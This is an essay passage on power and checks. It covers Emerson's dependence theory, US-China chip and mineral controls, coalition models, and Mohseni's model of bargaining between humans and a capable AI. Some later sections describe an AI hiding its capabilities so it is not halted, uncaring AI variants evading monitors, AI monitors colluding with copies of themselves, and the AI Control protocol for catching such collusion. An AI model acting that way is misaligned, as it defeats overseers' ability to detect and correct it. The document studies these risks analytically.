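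A weaker party can reduce the stronger party's power by finding another supplier, or increase its own by joining a coalition such as a trade union. It can also give the stronger party status, which makes that party care more about the relationship. Emerson gave the example of a group whose most valued member could easily leave. On an invented scale, the group's dependence on that member is 5 and the member's dependence on the group is 1. Honours or extra pay that the member could not get elsewhere might raise the member's dependence to 5, and the group could then make demands in return.

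The weaker party may also get used to giving in. Emerson called this "cost reduction" and distinguished it from rebalancing, because it makes obedience less painful but leaves the dependence unchanged. Patients who stop minding that software decides their treatment do not gain any way to contest its decisions.

### Mutual dependence and the hub of a network

Two parties that depend on each other equally still have power over each other, and if both need the relationship badly, each can control much of what the other does. Many scholars of international relations have expected mutual dependence to make states behave better. Joseph Nye, for example, argued that states with entangled economies and information systems are less likely to launch cyberattacks on each other, since they would also damage themselves.

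Farrell and Newman (2019) think this view overlooks the shape of the networks that connect states. New members of a network tend to join where most others already are, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines "weaponized interdependence" more generally, as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

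SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, shows how a hub can grow out of an attempt to avoid dependence. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York was developing a messaging system. European banks and the bank's American competitors feared relying on it, so a group of them built SWIFT as a jointly owned alternative. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks had used two of Emerson's remedies, a new supplier and a coalition, and had created a service that almost every bank in the world now needed. The United States and its allies later used it to gather information and to shut out adversaries.

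A government that controls a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use that control. The United States could collect huge amounts of data from the internet companies on its territory, but Farrell and Newman found that it had no domestic institutions that could order those companies to cut other countries off. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has so many sellers that no government can close off the supply at a single point.

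### AI chips and the minerals in them

China wants advanced American chips for AI, and the United States needs Chinese minerals for products that include chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium and other critical minerals to the United States to retaliate for wider American chip controls. In October 2025 it restricted rare earths, magnets and even products with trace Chinese content. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, called these China's strictest such controls yet and noted that they gave it more leverage before a meeting between the two presidents. China's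 controls helped push the United States to back down, and the two sides agreed to a truce that autumn.

The truce came under strain in November 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule about data centres in third countries, where Chinese companies had been renting the chips they could not import. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from evading existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. It also requires one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers. The rule is an example of the chokepoint effect, since a Malaysian data centre may have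 to turn away a Chinese customer because the United States controls the supply of its chips.

China warned of countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the pause on its mineral ban. Zhou Mi, a researcher at its Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was being patient and still had "many options". Mutual dependence probably helps explain this restraint, but The Straits Times gives other reasons. Xi Jinping wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. Trump had also just pressed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to bring back as chief executive Jensen Huang, who champions sales to China.

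Meanwhile, the American and Chinese governments are each trying to depend less on the other. Seth (2026) reports in *Can the US and its allies break China's grip on rare earths* that a senior American official wants to cut dependence on China along the whole supply chain, and that Washington hosted a June summit on AI supply chains called Pax Silica. China began earlier. Farrell and Newman describe how the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers, after which Beijing appears to have rethought its reliance on foreign chips. They expect that the more a state uses its control of a network's hub against others, the more reason others will have to leave the network.

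Restricted chips also get past the American chokepoint. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates what stricter enforcement would achieve. The table shows how many times more AI computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use.

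| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, in exchange for deals | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

In either column, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. But Huang and others argue that strict controls would speed up Chinese production. If they are right, we should compare looser controls and slow growth with strict controls and fast growth, and the lead in 2030 is five times in both cases. Strict controls would still widen the gap in the meantime, to 12 times in 2027. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts who expect the controls to partly limit computing power now and to speed up the move to domestic chips. The article appeared in Chinese state media, which have an interest in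 presenting the controls as self-defeating, but the history of ZTE supports the second prediction.

### A model of bargaining with AI

The United States and China can each look for other suppliers. People may have fewer options if they depend on an AI far more capable than they are. A common hope is that humans and AI will always need each other, so the relationship will stay good for both. Biologists call such a relationship a mutualism. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a mathematical model to work out when that hope would be justified.

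Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land and energy. Humans get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is

*u* = 1 − e^(−*sx*)

where *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, which gives a payoff of about 0.63. This is the baseline, and the question is whether humans end up above or below it.

The AI wants to produce as much as it can of whatever its goal is. Its output is

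- κ(1 − *x*) if humans get at least the share *m* that sustains their labour, institutions and infrastructure;
- θκ(1 − *x*) if they get less.

Here κ (kappa) is the AI's capability, its output per unit of resources, and θ (theta) is its independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help. At θ = 0 it can do nothing alone, and at θ = 1 it does not need people.

Each side's disagreement point is what it gets if the two fail to agree. Humans lose a fraction δ (delta) of their baseline, perhaps through war or perhaps only because the AI outbids them for land and energy. The AI gets κ(θ − γ), where γ (gamma) is the damage humans can do to it, as a fraction of the most it could produce. The agreement is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points, weighted by their bargaining power. This applies even without formal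 negotiations, as long as each side's conduct affects the other and the division reflects what would happen if they stopped cooperating.

Bargaining guarantees humans only what they would get if no agreement were reached (their disagreement point), and this may be worse than the baseline in which AI never existed. Humans could therefore accept a peaceful agreement because refusing it would be worse, and still be worse off than in that baseline.

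### Working the numbers

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so *s* = 5. Humans then reach their old payoff with a share *x* of 0.2, where 5*x* = 1. Suppose also that sustaining human labour takes a share of 0.3, that the AI's capability is 100, and that it does not care about people. Assume for now that humans cannot damage the AI.

| Independence (θ) | AI's output alone | AI's output if humans get 0.3 | Human shares that leave both sides better off |
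|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 70 | From 0.3 to just under 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | From 0.3 to just under 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 70 | None |
| 1.0 | 100 | 70 | None |

Exchange can protect humans only while θ is below 0.7. Above that, the AI produces more by keeping everything than by trading for human help. In general, θ must be below 1 minus the share that sustains human labour or the share that restores the baseline, whichever is larger. This limit does not depend on capability. If κ were 1,000, every output in the table would be ten times as large, but the limit would still be 0.7.

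Humans can also protect themselves by threatening to cause damage. If a fully independent AI could produce 100 units alone, leaving humans a share of 0.2 would mean giving up 20. It will do so only if it would lose more than that in a conflict, so humans must be able to destroy over a fifth of its output. The same threat protects humans less as the AI becomes more capable. Being able to destroy 30 units is enough when the AI could produce 100, but far too little when it could produce 1,000, because 30 is then 3 per cent of its output.

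The two kinds of leverage add up. At θ = 0.8, human help alone is worth too little to secure a share of 0.3, but help combined with the ability to destroy 15 per cent of the AI's potential output is enough. A relationship that rests on threats alone would still be a check, though Mohseni does not count it as a mutualism because the AI would be better off without people.

Humans may accept an agreement that leaves them worse off than before, even when another agreement could benefit both sides. Suppose sustaining human labour takes a share of only 0.1, and humans would lose half their baseline payoff of 0.63 if talks failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them a share only slightly above 0.1, for a payoff of about 0.39. They would accept because failed talks would leave them with 0.32.

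Mohseni ran the model for more than 16,000 combinations of parameters. In 62 per cent of them, some division would have benefited both sides even if the AI did not care about people, but bargaining reached such a division in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts, but they show that dependence alone is a poor guide to how people would fare.

### After leverage is gone

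If a fully independent AI has nothing to fear from humans, they stay above the baseline only if it cares about them. Mohseni measures this care by α (alpha), the weight the AI gives to the human payoff. With the numbers above, α must be at least 0.76 when κ is 10 and at least 0.97 when κ is 100. The exact values depend on the units of the two payoffs. The rise towards 1 also depends on the premise that the AI's use for extra resources grows without limit relative to their value to humans. If the AI could have enough resources, a much lower α would keep humans above the baseline.

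A high payoff would not give people a check on the AI. They might live comfortably but have no way to correct it, like the people owned by the mild-tempered slaveholder. Mohseni addresses this by assuming that humans value control as well as consumption. Some care for people is then necessary even if the AI's goals are limited. The more likely people are to use their control to correct the AI, the more it must care about them to accept that control.

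Humans may foresee all this and halt development while they still can. The AI could offer good terms for the future, but an offer from a party that is growing stronger is hard to believe. People may therefore halt development even when continuing could have left both sides better off. Making the AI somewhat more caring does not necessarily prevent this. In one of Mohseni's examples, such wasteful halts occurred in 65 per cent of possible futures with an uncaring AI and in 86 per cent with a moderately caring one, because care also improved the early agreement that humans would give up by continuing. A binding commitment would solve the problem, but people would have to secure one while they still had leverage.

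They would also need to know when to stop. If they halt any AI they find to be highly capable, every such AI has a reason to hide its abilities if hiding them has few enough drawbacks, even an AI that cares about people but values continuing to operate. The check then fails because the people applying it lack the information they need.

Competition among AI systems creates another problem, because an AI that gives resources to people has fewer left to spread with. Suppose caring variants leave humans 0.2 of their resources and uncaring ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 90 per cent of the uncaring variants and take half their resources, the expected penalty is 0.45, which is more than the 0.2 that caring variants give up, so the caring variants persist. If monitors catch only 30 per cent, the penalty falls to 0.15 and the uncaring variants spread. If the monitors are themselves AI systems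 from the same population, then even at the 90 per cent rate, too few honest monitors remain to stop the uncaring variants once these exceed about 56 per cent of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside that population.

### Which humans keep leverage

The discussion so far has treated humans as one party in the bargaining, but an AI or its owner may depend on a few people and hardly at all on the rest. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, whether a single supplier or a coalition that sells jointly.

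The same logic applied to the dispute over Claude. If all the Department of War's suppliers had insisted on Anthropic's two prohibitions, officials would have had a harder choice.

In another of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as chips. The elite stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until θ reaches 0.92, while everyone else needs a level of care of α = 0.81 when θ is 0.5. But Mohseni gave everyone else less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. With the elite's values for both, everyone else would need no care at θ = 0.5, so the gap comes from those assumptions and not from control of chips alone. One reason to expect ordinary workers to have less bargaining power is that they cannot avoid undercutting one another.

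Controlling the chip supply may therefore keep AI in check without protecting most people, who would then depend on whoever controls the chips. Similarly, if AI remains a tool, the second party in the model is the people who control it. α becomes how much they care about everyone else, and θ the fraction of their productivity they would keep if everyone else stopped working. This reading suits the present better, since companies and governments own the computers and decide what the systems do. The model then also applies to rulers and employers, whose declining need for people is central to the theory of gradual disempowerment. Mohseni cites research that found that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes are less accountable to those citizens.

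### Whether AI will go on needing people

Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, that it gains bargaining power, and that humans become less able to damage it and have more to lose from conflict. Mohseni does not derive any of these assumptions from the model. If θ stops rising at 0.5, exchange can protect people indefinitely under the same equations.

Mohseni reports that several people expect AI to keep needing humans. The economics writer Noah Smith argues from comparative advantage that even if AI is better than people at everything, its supply is limited, so it makes sense to use it where its lead is greatest and leave other work to humans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks people will keep an advantage because they care about other people. Economists have also suggested that new tasks for humans may keep appearing.

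Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that human help is worth something, which means θ is below 1. To protect people, that help must be worth more than the share of resources they need. At θ = 0.9, it adds at most a tenth of what the AI could produce, which is too little if people need a fifth of the resources. Smith himself accepts that if energy can be turned into computing power, it might be advantageous to starve people and build more AI.

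The strongest reason for optimism is that people may become very cheap to support. If AI made resources 50 times as productive in human hands, a share of 0.02 would give people their old payoff. If sustaining their labour took no more than that share, exchange could protect them until θ reached 0.98. The outcome therefore depends on whether the cost of supporting people falls faster than the value of their work. Mohseni doubts that this cost can keep falling, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

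An AI that needs nothing from people might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then keep their baseline, but this would last only as long as the AI did not want their resources. If that changed, they would have no way to stop it.

The model also simplifies dependence by treating human help as all or nothing. If people get at least the share *m*, the AI is fully productive, and if they get less, it loses everything they contribute. Real dependence varies between groups of workers. A strike by the few engineers who maintain a power grid could do more damage than one by millions of office workers, and AI could replace either group decades before the other.

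Mohseni names two developments that would end the dependence: AI that can do all human work and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. Rhodium Group judges that AI cannot yet build its own successors without human intervention, though it may soon. Even then, it would need people to mine gallium, build chip factories and repair power lines until robots could do those jobs. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people, as well as what AI systems can do.

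## Alliances that create or undo checks

Workers who would undercut one another if they bargained separately can gain leverage by bargaining together. Banding together also works against someone who tries to dominate a group by force, and people did it long before courts or parliaments existed.

African great apes and people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states live under dominant individuals, but nomadic hunter-gatherers mostly do not. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that foragers want to dominate others as much as anyone does, but the rest of the band combines against whoever tries. The band starts with criticism and ridicule, goes on to disobedience, and in extreme cases deserts or kills the offender. Course notes from SIUE, an American university, give the foragers' maxim as "Dominate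 if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." *Hierarchy in the Forest* (Boehm, 2001) describes the resulting equality as a hierarchy with the weak on top.

An alliance can stop the strongest actor only if all the others combined are stronger. In a band of 20 adults they almost certainly are, since four ordinary people can overpower someone three times as strong as any of them.

People may have enough combined strength to check a powerful person and still not use it. *The Inverted Pyramid* (2011) quotes Boehm, who expected equality wherever people live in "small, locally autonomous" groups. In such a group, everyone can see what a bully does and hear what the others think of it. Most settled farming societies were despotic, although their rulers were just as outnumbered. One likely reason is that a ruler with stored grain can reward supporters. Another is that thousands of strangers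 find it hard to agree on when to resist.

### Why people wronged separately fail to resist together

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast builds a theory of constitutional government around the problem of coordinating citizens to defend their rights. In his theory, officials respect limits when it is in their interest, that is, when they expect citizens to react together if they overstep.

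Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, assign numerical payoffs to Weingast's game. A leader can take wealth from either of two citizens. Each theft costs the victim 6 and brings the leader 3, because half of what the leader takes is destroyed. A theft fails only if both citizens resist, and resisting is costly whether or not it succeeds.

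If the leader robs both, each has a reason to resist as long as the other does too. The leader can avoid this risk by robbing only A and giving B 1 of the 3 units. B is then better off doing nothing, and A gives in because it cannot win alone. The leader keeps 2 units instead of the 6 from robbing both, but faces no opposition. Together, the citizens lose 5 units, which they could have prevented.

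Weingast thought that repeating the game could help, since B might support A now so that A would support B later. Cason and Mui noticed that repetition also lets the leader punish B for resisting, by robbing B in the next round and paying A. Leaders in their laboratory experiment did this. Repeating the game reduced the thefts, but leaders still tried to divide the citizens at least half the time.

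Two changes made resistance more common. In one version, the experimenters reshuffled the labels A and B every round, so that the leader could not tell who had resisted earlier. Beneficiaries then sided with victims significantly more often. In another, A and B could privately tell each other whether they meant to resist. Citizens coordinated better through these messages than through the record of past resistance, although the messages were not binding. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found that joint resistance succeeded in 58 per cent of cases when people could write freely to each other, against 15 per cent with more restricted messages. Standard theory cannot explain this, because a selfish beneficiary would never resist, whatever the messages. Some subjects evidently disliked the leader's conduct enough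 to pay to stop it, and writing to each other let them find others who felt the same way.

The stakes in these experiments were small, and participants did not risk prison. But Cason and Mui found the same rates of theft and resistance when each decision-maker was a group rather than an individual.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War was similar in some ways. OpenAI may have had its own good reasons for its deal with the department, but a supplier in its position gains from staying out of the dispute. The trade associations' joint brief for Anthropic served the same purpose as Cason and Mui's reshuffled labels, since it gave the government no single firm to punish.

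### Agreed limits

Two people can agree by message when to resist, but millions need a public sign that they all recognise. A written constitution can supply one. If everyone knows that the ruler may not tax without parliament's consent, then when the ruler does, each citizen knows that the others have also seen a violation. The limit need not be the best one possible, as long as it is clear enough that people on different sides would agree on what violates it.

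*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* summarizes what economists think a constitution needs to enforce itself. It must publicly set clear enough limits and benefit both the ruler and the citizens who agree to it. If a limit protects only one faction, the other has no reason to defend it.

Weingast's main historical case is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Tories had tolerated the Crown's moves against their Whig opponents. When James II turned on the Tories too, the two parties joined to replace him and listed the royal acts that both would treat as violations in future. Weingast (2005) adds in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of crises like this. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to agree on limits in advance, because a ruler who robs one side at a time may never provoke such a crisis.

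*Political and Institutional Development in England* (Koyama 2026) uses data on 750 members of the Restoration Parliament to argue that the settlement's main achievement was instead a solid coalition of elites who had stopped fighting over religion and other questions that had divided them for most of the century. If so, the written limits may have lasted because a coalition already existed to defend them. This is compatible with the earlier reading, but it implies that publishing a list of limits will do little where the groups meant to enforce it are still at odds.

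In the American election of 1800, beneficiaries changed sides. The governing Federalists had used their powers in ways their opponents thought so illegitimate that Madison and Jefferson believed the Constitution had failed. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Weingast explains that enough Federalist voters agreed with Jefferson to remove their own president, John Adams. Like citizen B, these voters benefited from the government's conduct, but they still resisted it.

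### Coalitions that their own members can break

Weingast's citizens could trust each other once they had agreed to resist, but allies may also have to worry about what happens after they win. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) for groups such as juntas and politburos, where no court will enforce a promise among the winners.

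In their model, each actor has a strength, which could stand for troops, votes or money. A group's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. Under majority rule, a group can expel the rest of a coalition if it has more than half of the coalition's total strength. Expelled members lose everything, including their strength. The members who remain at the end divide the spoils in proportion to their strength.

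A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that is both strong enough to expel the others and self-enforcing itself. The definition refers to itself, but one can apply it by starting from the smallest groups:

- One actor alone is self-enforcing, since there is nobody left to expel.
- Two actors of unequal strength are not, because the stronger will expel the weaker.
- Three actors are self-enforcing if none is stronger than the other two combined. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be the next to go, and so refuses.

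When several self-enforcing coalitions are strong enough to take over, the one with the least total strength wins, because its members get the largest shares.

If four actors have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10, a coalition needs more than 11 of the total 22 for a majority. The three weaker actors have 12 together, and the one with 5 cannot expel the other two, who have 7. Their alliance is stable and excludes the strongest actor. The strongest actor might try to break the alliance by offering the weakest a better deal, since the two would have a majority, but the weakest knows it would be expelled afterwards. The strongest actor is stronger than any two of the others combined, so no one or two of them can safely accept its offers.

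If the 10 grows to 13, it outweighs the other three together and rules alone.

If the actor with strength 5 grows to 8 and the strongest stays at 10, the three weaker actors have 15 between them, a bigger margin over the strongest than before. Yet their alliance fails, because the actor with 8 could expel the other two, who have only 7 together. Those two foresee this and will not join. The stable winning coalition is made up of the actors with 3, 8 and 10, because no member outweighs the other two combined.

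| Strengths | Stable winner | Shares of the spoils |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | 25%, 33% and 42% |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 alone | 100% |
| 3, 4, 8, 10 | 3, 8 and 10 | 14%, 38% and 48% |

An ally's rise in strength from 5 to 8 has removed the check on the strongest actor. It has also reduced the ally's own share from 42 to 38 per cent. The ally would have done better to stop just short of 7, the point at which its partners could no longer restrain it.

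The actor with strength 4 ends up with nothing, although it is stronger than the actor with strength 3. The actors with strengths 8 and 10 need a third member in their ruling coalition, because without one the stronger would expel the other, and a weaker third member takes a smaller share. If the excluded actor could reduce its strength to 2.5, it would replace the actor with strength 3. Below 2 it would be useless, since the strongest member would then outweigh the other two combined. The weakest member of the coalition therefore matters far more than its size suggests, and the actor with strength 8 has a strong interest in protecting it.

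Suppose three mid-sized AI companies, or three countries, agree to hold back a much larger rival. In this model, a breakthrough at one of them helps the alliance only up to a point, after which the other two have more reason to fear their partner than the rival.

### What the model leaves out

Allies usually lose some of their strength when they combine. An alliance of parties with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 has 12 units against an opponent's 10, so it fails if quarrels and poor coordination waste more than a sixth of its strength. But some alliances are stronger than their members' separate strengths added together, as when one party has soldiers and the other has the data to direct them.

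Old enmities also affect who will fight alongside whom. Vinogradova and Galam's *Rational Instability in the Natural Coalition Forming* (2012) models countries that choose between two camps based on their history with one another rather than their strength. Its example is Spain, England and France between 1521 and 1604, when all three were hostile to one another. With only two camps, two enemies always had to share one, and each country would have preferred to be alone in the other. Alliances in such a triangle can keep shifting even if no country's strength changes.

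The model's result depends heavily on its rule that expelled actors lose everything. Suppose the 3, the 4 and the 8 shut the 10 out of power, but the 10 keeps its forces. If the 8 then turned on its partners, it would face the 10 alone and lose. So the alliance that the model rules out could hold as long as the common enemy survived. This fits the common pattern of wartime allies falling out after victory.

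The result also depends on how much strength it takes to expel someone. If defence is easier than attack, a group may need more than a bare majority, say 60 per cent. With strengths 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker actors have only 55 per cent of the total and can no longer exclude the 10. The stable winning coalition becomes 3, 4 and 10, because the 10 has just under 60 per cent of that coalition's strength and cannot expel its partners.

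Finally, promises in the model are not binding. If they were, the 8 could commit itself never to expel the 3 and the 4, and their alliance would become possible again. But the 10 could make binding promises too. The 3 and the 10 together hold 13 of the 25 units, a majority, and with proportional shares the 3 would get 23 per cent by joining the 10, against 20 per cent in the alliance with the 4 and the 8. Enforceable agreements do not always strengthen checks on power, because they can also help a strong actor recruit weaker ones.

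Roger Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) shows why a strong leader might want limits on their own power. A would-be ruler needs supporters to defeat rivals, but they fear being cheated after the victory. The ruler can recruit more of them by setting up a court or council where all of them would hear if one were cheated, and could jointly bring the ruler down. This works for the same reason as the messages in Cason and Mui's experiment, but it protects only the members of the court or council. Everyone else may face a ruler strengthened by loyal supporters.

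Rulers also work to prevent alliances against them. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on how dictators guard against palace coups and mass protests. Dictators appoint loyal people to posts that require competence, and they restrict the media even though their officials then perform worse. A dictator who accepts these drawbacks presumably thinks an alliance among subordinates or citizens is a real danger.

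### Whether concentrated power calls forth opposition

If alliances against the strongest formed reliably, nobody would need to plan for them. In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith came close to saying that they do. He thought that in industries with a few giant firms, strong buyers and strong unions provided the restraint that economists had expected from competition among sellers. He called this "countervailing power" and thought it had developed in response to the giants' own power. For example, the steel companies faced a powerful steelworkers' union, and large manufacturers faced retail chains that could bargain for low prices.

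Galbraith did not think countervailing power always arose without help. Farm workers and many others were too poorly organised to build any, and he saw supporting such groups as a major task of government. He also conceded that countervailing power fails during inflation. When customers will pay almost any price, an employer can grant a wage rise and pass on the cost, so the company and the union both gain at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler objected that Galbraith had given no reason why two powerful parties should ever pass their gains on to consumers instead of splitting them between themselves.

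Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states have no higher authority to protect them, so when one threatens to dominate, the others build up their own forces, copy its methods or form alliances against it. He later wrote that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". On this view, the dominance of the United States after the Cold War was unnatural and would not last.

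Waltz's theory predicts that states will combine against any state that threatens to dominate, and that systems with two or more great powers will be the normal condition. The evidence for this came mostly from modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tested it elsewhere with eight case studies, including the Assyrian Middle East, the rise of Rome, ancient India, and China before its unification. In these cases the outcome was instead hegemony "over and over again".

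The editors use several theories to explain why balancing fails. A successful alliance protects every state, including those that contributed nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. States close to the rising power may submit to it because they would be destroyed first. Those further away may join it to settle scores with a neighbour. States often cannot tell which state is the real danger, and an alliance against the old hegemon can help a new one emerge. A clever conqueror makes balancing harder by offering separate deals, as Weingast's leader does, and by bribing officials inside the states it means to attack. Reforms that would strengthen a threatened state also meet resistance at home from those who would lose by them.

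The book's eight case studies cannot show how common each outcome is, but it also surveys more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. According to Oxford University Press (2019), balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and Europe was exceptional in never having a single dominant power. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), which summarises a review of this and three other books, concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of Waltz's theory. It may still fit a weaker version, in which states try to balance but often fail.

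That leaves roughly even odds, which don't justify complacency. The conditions that preserved a balance may be more useful to know than the overall frequency. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who credited Europe's balance to new powers that kept entering from its edges, above all Russia and the United States. A balance also lasts longer where conquests take more resources to hold than they yield, because one state can grow far stronger than the rest when each conquest supplies the resources for the next.

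In AI, some of these conditions favor balancing against a leader and others favor the leader. Newcomers can still enter the industry, and rivals quickly copy the leaders' methods, which is the emulation Waltz described. American chip controls are partly an attempt to slow this copying. But the cost of computing power keeps most would-be entrants out, and if AI speeds up the development of better AI, a leader could use its lead to extend it, as empires sometimes used the gains from one conquest to make the next. Ancient states also had decades to notice a rising power, and most of those in the case studies still reacted too slowly or not at all.

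### When a checker joins the party it should check

Actors that check each other can also collude. In Galbraith's example, a company and a union fight each other until they find that both can profit at the customer's expense. The same can happen between a government and the leading AI company on its territory. Each is one of the few actors able to restrain the other. If they become partners, each may stop restraining the other, and third parties would then lose the protection the rivalry gave them.

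The coalition of 3, 8 and 10 gives one reason why this might happen. Here the 10 represents the company, the 8 a government that has grown stronger by using AI, and the 3 and the 4 groups such as courts and trade unions. The government could lead the weaker groups against the company, but they have reason to fear that it could then discard them. The government does better to join the company and keep one weak partner. In the model, the two cannot rule as a pair because the company, being stronger, would expel the government.

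Real governments and companies may be more stable partners than that, because they supply each other with different things. The company needs contracts, electricity and legal protection, and the government needs models it cannot build itself. By Emerson's rule, this dependence gives each power over the other, and neither gains by expelling its partner. Mutual dependence can restrain both sides in a dispute, but here it holds together an alliance that faces less restraint from outside.

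Governments and AI companies can cooperate without colluding. A government needs a working relationship with the companies to learn what their systems can do, and an agency hostile to the industry will get little information from it. Cooperation becomes dangerous when both sides stand to lose from enforcing the rules. A ministry whose operations depend on a company's model will hesitate to have that model withdrawn, even if another ministry has found something wrong with it.

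In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole worked out when a supervisor will collude with those being supervised. Suppose an inspector finds a violation, and the company would gain 10 if the inspector kept quiet. The company could offer up to 10, but secret payments are awkward, so the inspector might value the favour at only 80 per cent of its cost. The inspector will then report the violation only if reporting is worth at least 8. The authority can raise the reward for reporting, reduce what silence is worth to the company, or make favours harder to deliver, for example by banning inspectors from taking jobs with companies they have inspected. The favour is often continued business. Before Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001, its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, was earning more from it for other services than for the audit.

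AI systems could collude too, and some already have in simulations. Competing sellers limit one another's prices, since any that charges too much loses customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. If one cut its price, the others responded with a price war and then gradually returned to high prices. Competition law mostly requires evidence of an agreement between companies, but the programs kept prices high without one.

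The same worry applies when developers use one AI system to watch another. Two copies of a model have the same training and tend to reason alike, so each can predict what the other will do without communicating. This removes much of the difficulty that keeps Weingast's citizens from acting together. Mohseni's advice to choose monitors from outside the population they watch would help, though models from different developers may still have learned from much of the same data.

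People can also exploit the weakness of alliances to break up collusion. In many countries the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess escapes punishment, so each member worries that another will confess first. The leader in Weingast's game divides potential allies in a similar way, but for a worse purpose. It is unclear what immunity would mean to an AI system, but developers can at least make it risky for one to stay silent about another's sabotage. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) had one copy of a model look for hidden flaws in code that another copy had written. They mixed in samples they knew to be flawed, so a monitor that let the other copy's sabotage pass would probably also pass some of these and be caught. The method works only if the monitor cannot tell the planted flaws from the real ones.

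## Modelling checks among many actors over time

An actor with several rivals has to decide how much of its strength to use on each. A regulator that puts most of its investigators on one AI company has few left for the others, and a country that sends half its army to help an ally is weaker at home. The power-allocation game models how actors divide their strength, whereas the model of self-enforcing coalitions shows only which group can win. *The Power Allocation Game on A Network* (Li and Morse, 2018) sets out the game for countries in conflict, and *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (Zhang, Li and Mei, 2025) extends it and tests it on historical data.

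### Who presses whom

The game takes place on a signed network, a map in which each link between two countries is either friendly or hostile. Each country has a given amount of strength, which it divides among itself, its friends and its enemies. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the amount that country *i* spends on country *j*. These amounts fill a square table, or matrix. Each row shows where one country's strength goes, and each column shows what one country receives, as help or as pressure. The safety of country *i* is

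*s*ᵢ = Σ(enemies *j*) *x*ᵢⱼ + Σ(friends *j*) *x*ⱼᵢ − Σ(enemies *j*) *x*ⱼᵢ

The first sum is what the country uses against its enemies. The second is what its friends give it, plus what it keeps, since each country counts as its own friend. The third is what its enemies use against it. A country is safe if the first two sums together are greater than the third, precarious if they equal it, and in danger if they are less.

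Strength used against an enemy counts in full towards a country's own safety, just like strength kept at home. A country without friends therefore has a score equal to its strength minus the pressure on it, however it divides that strength. Of the ways a country can use its strength, only helping a friend lowers its own score.

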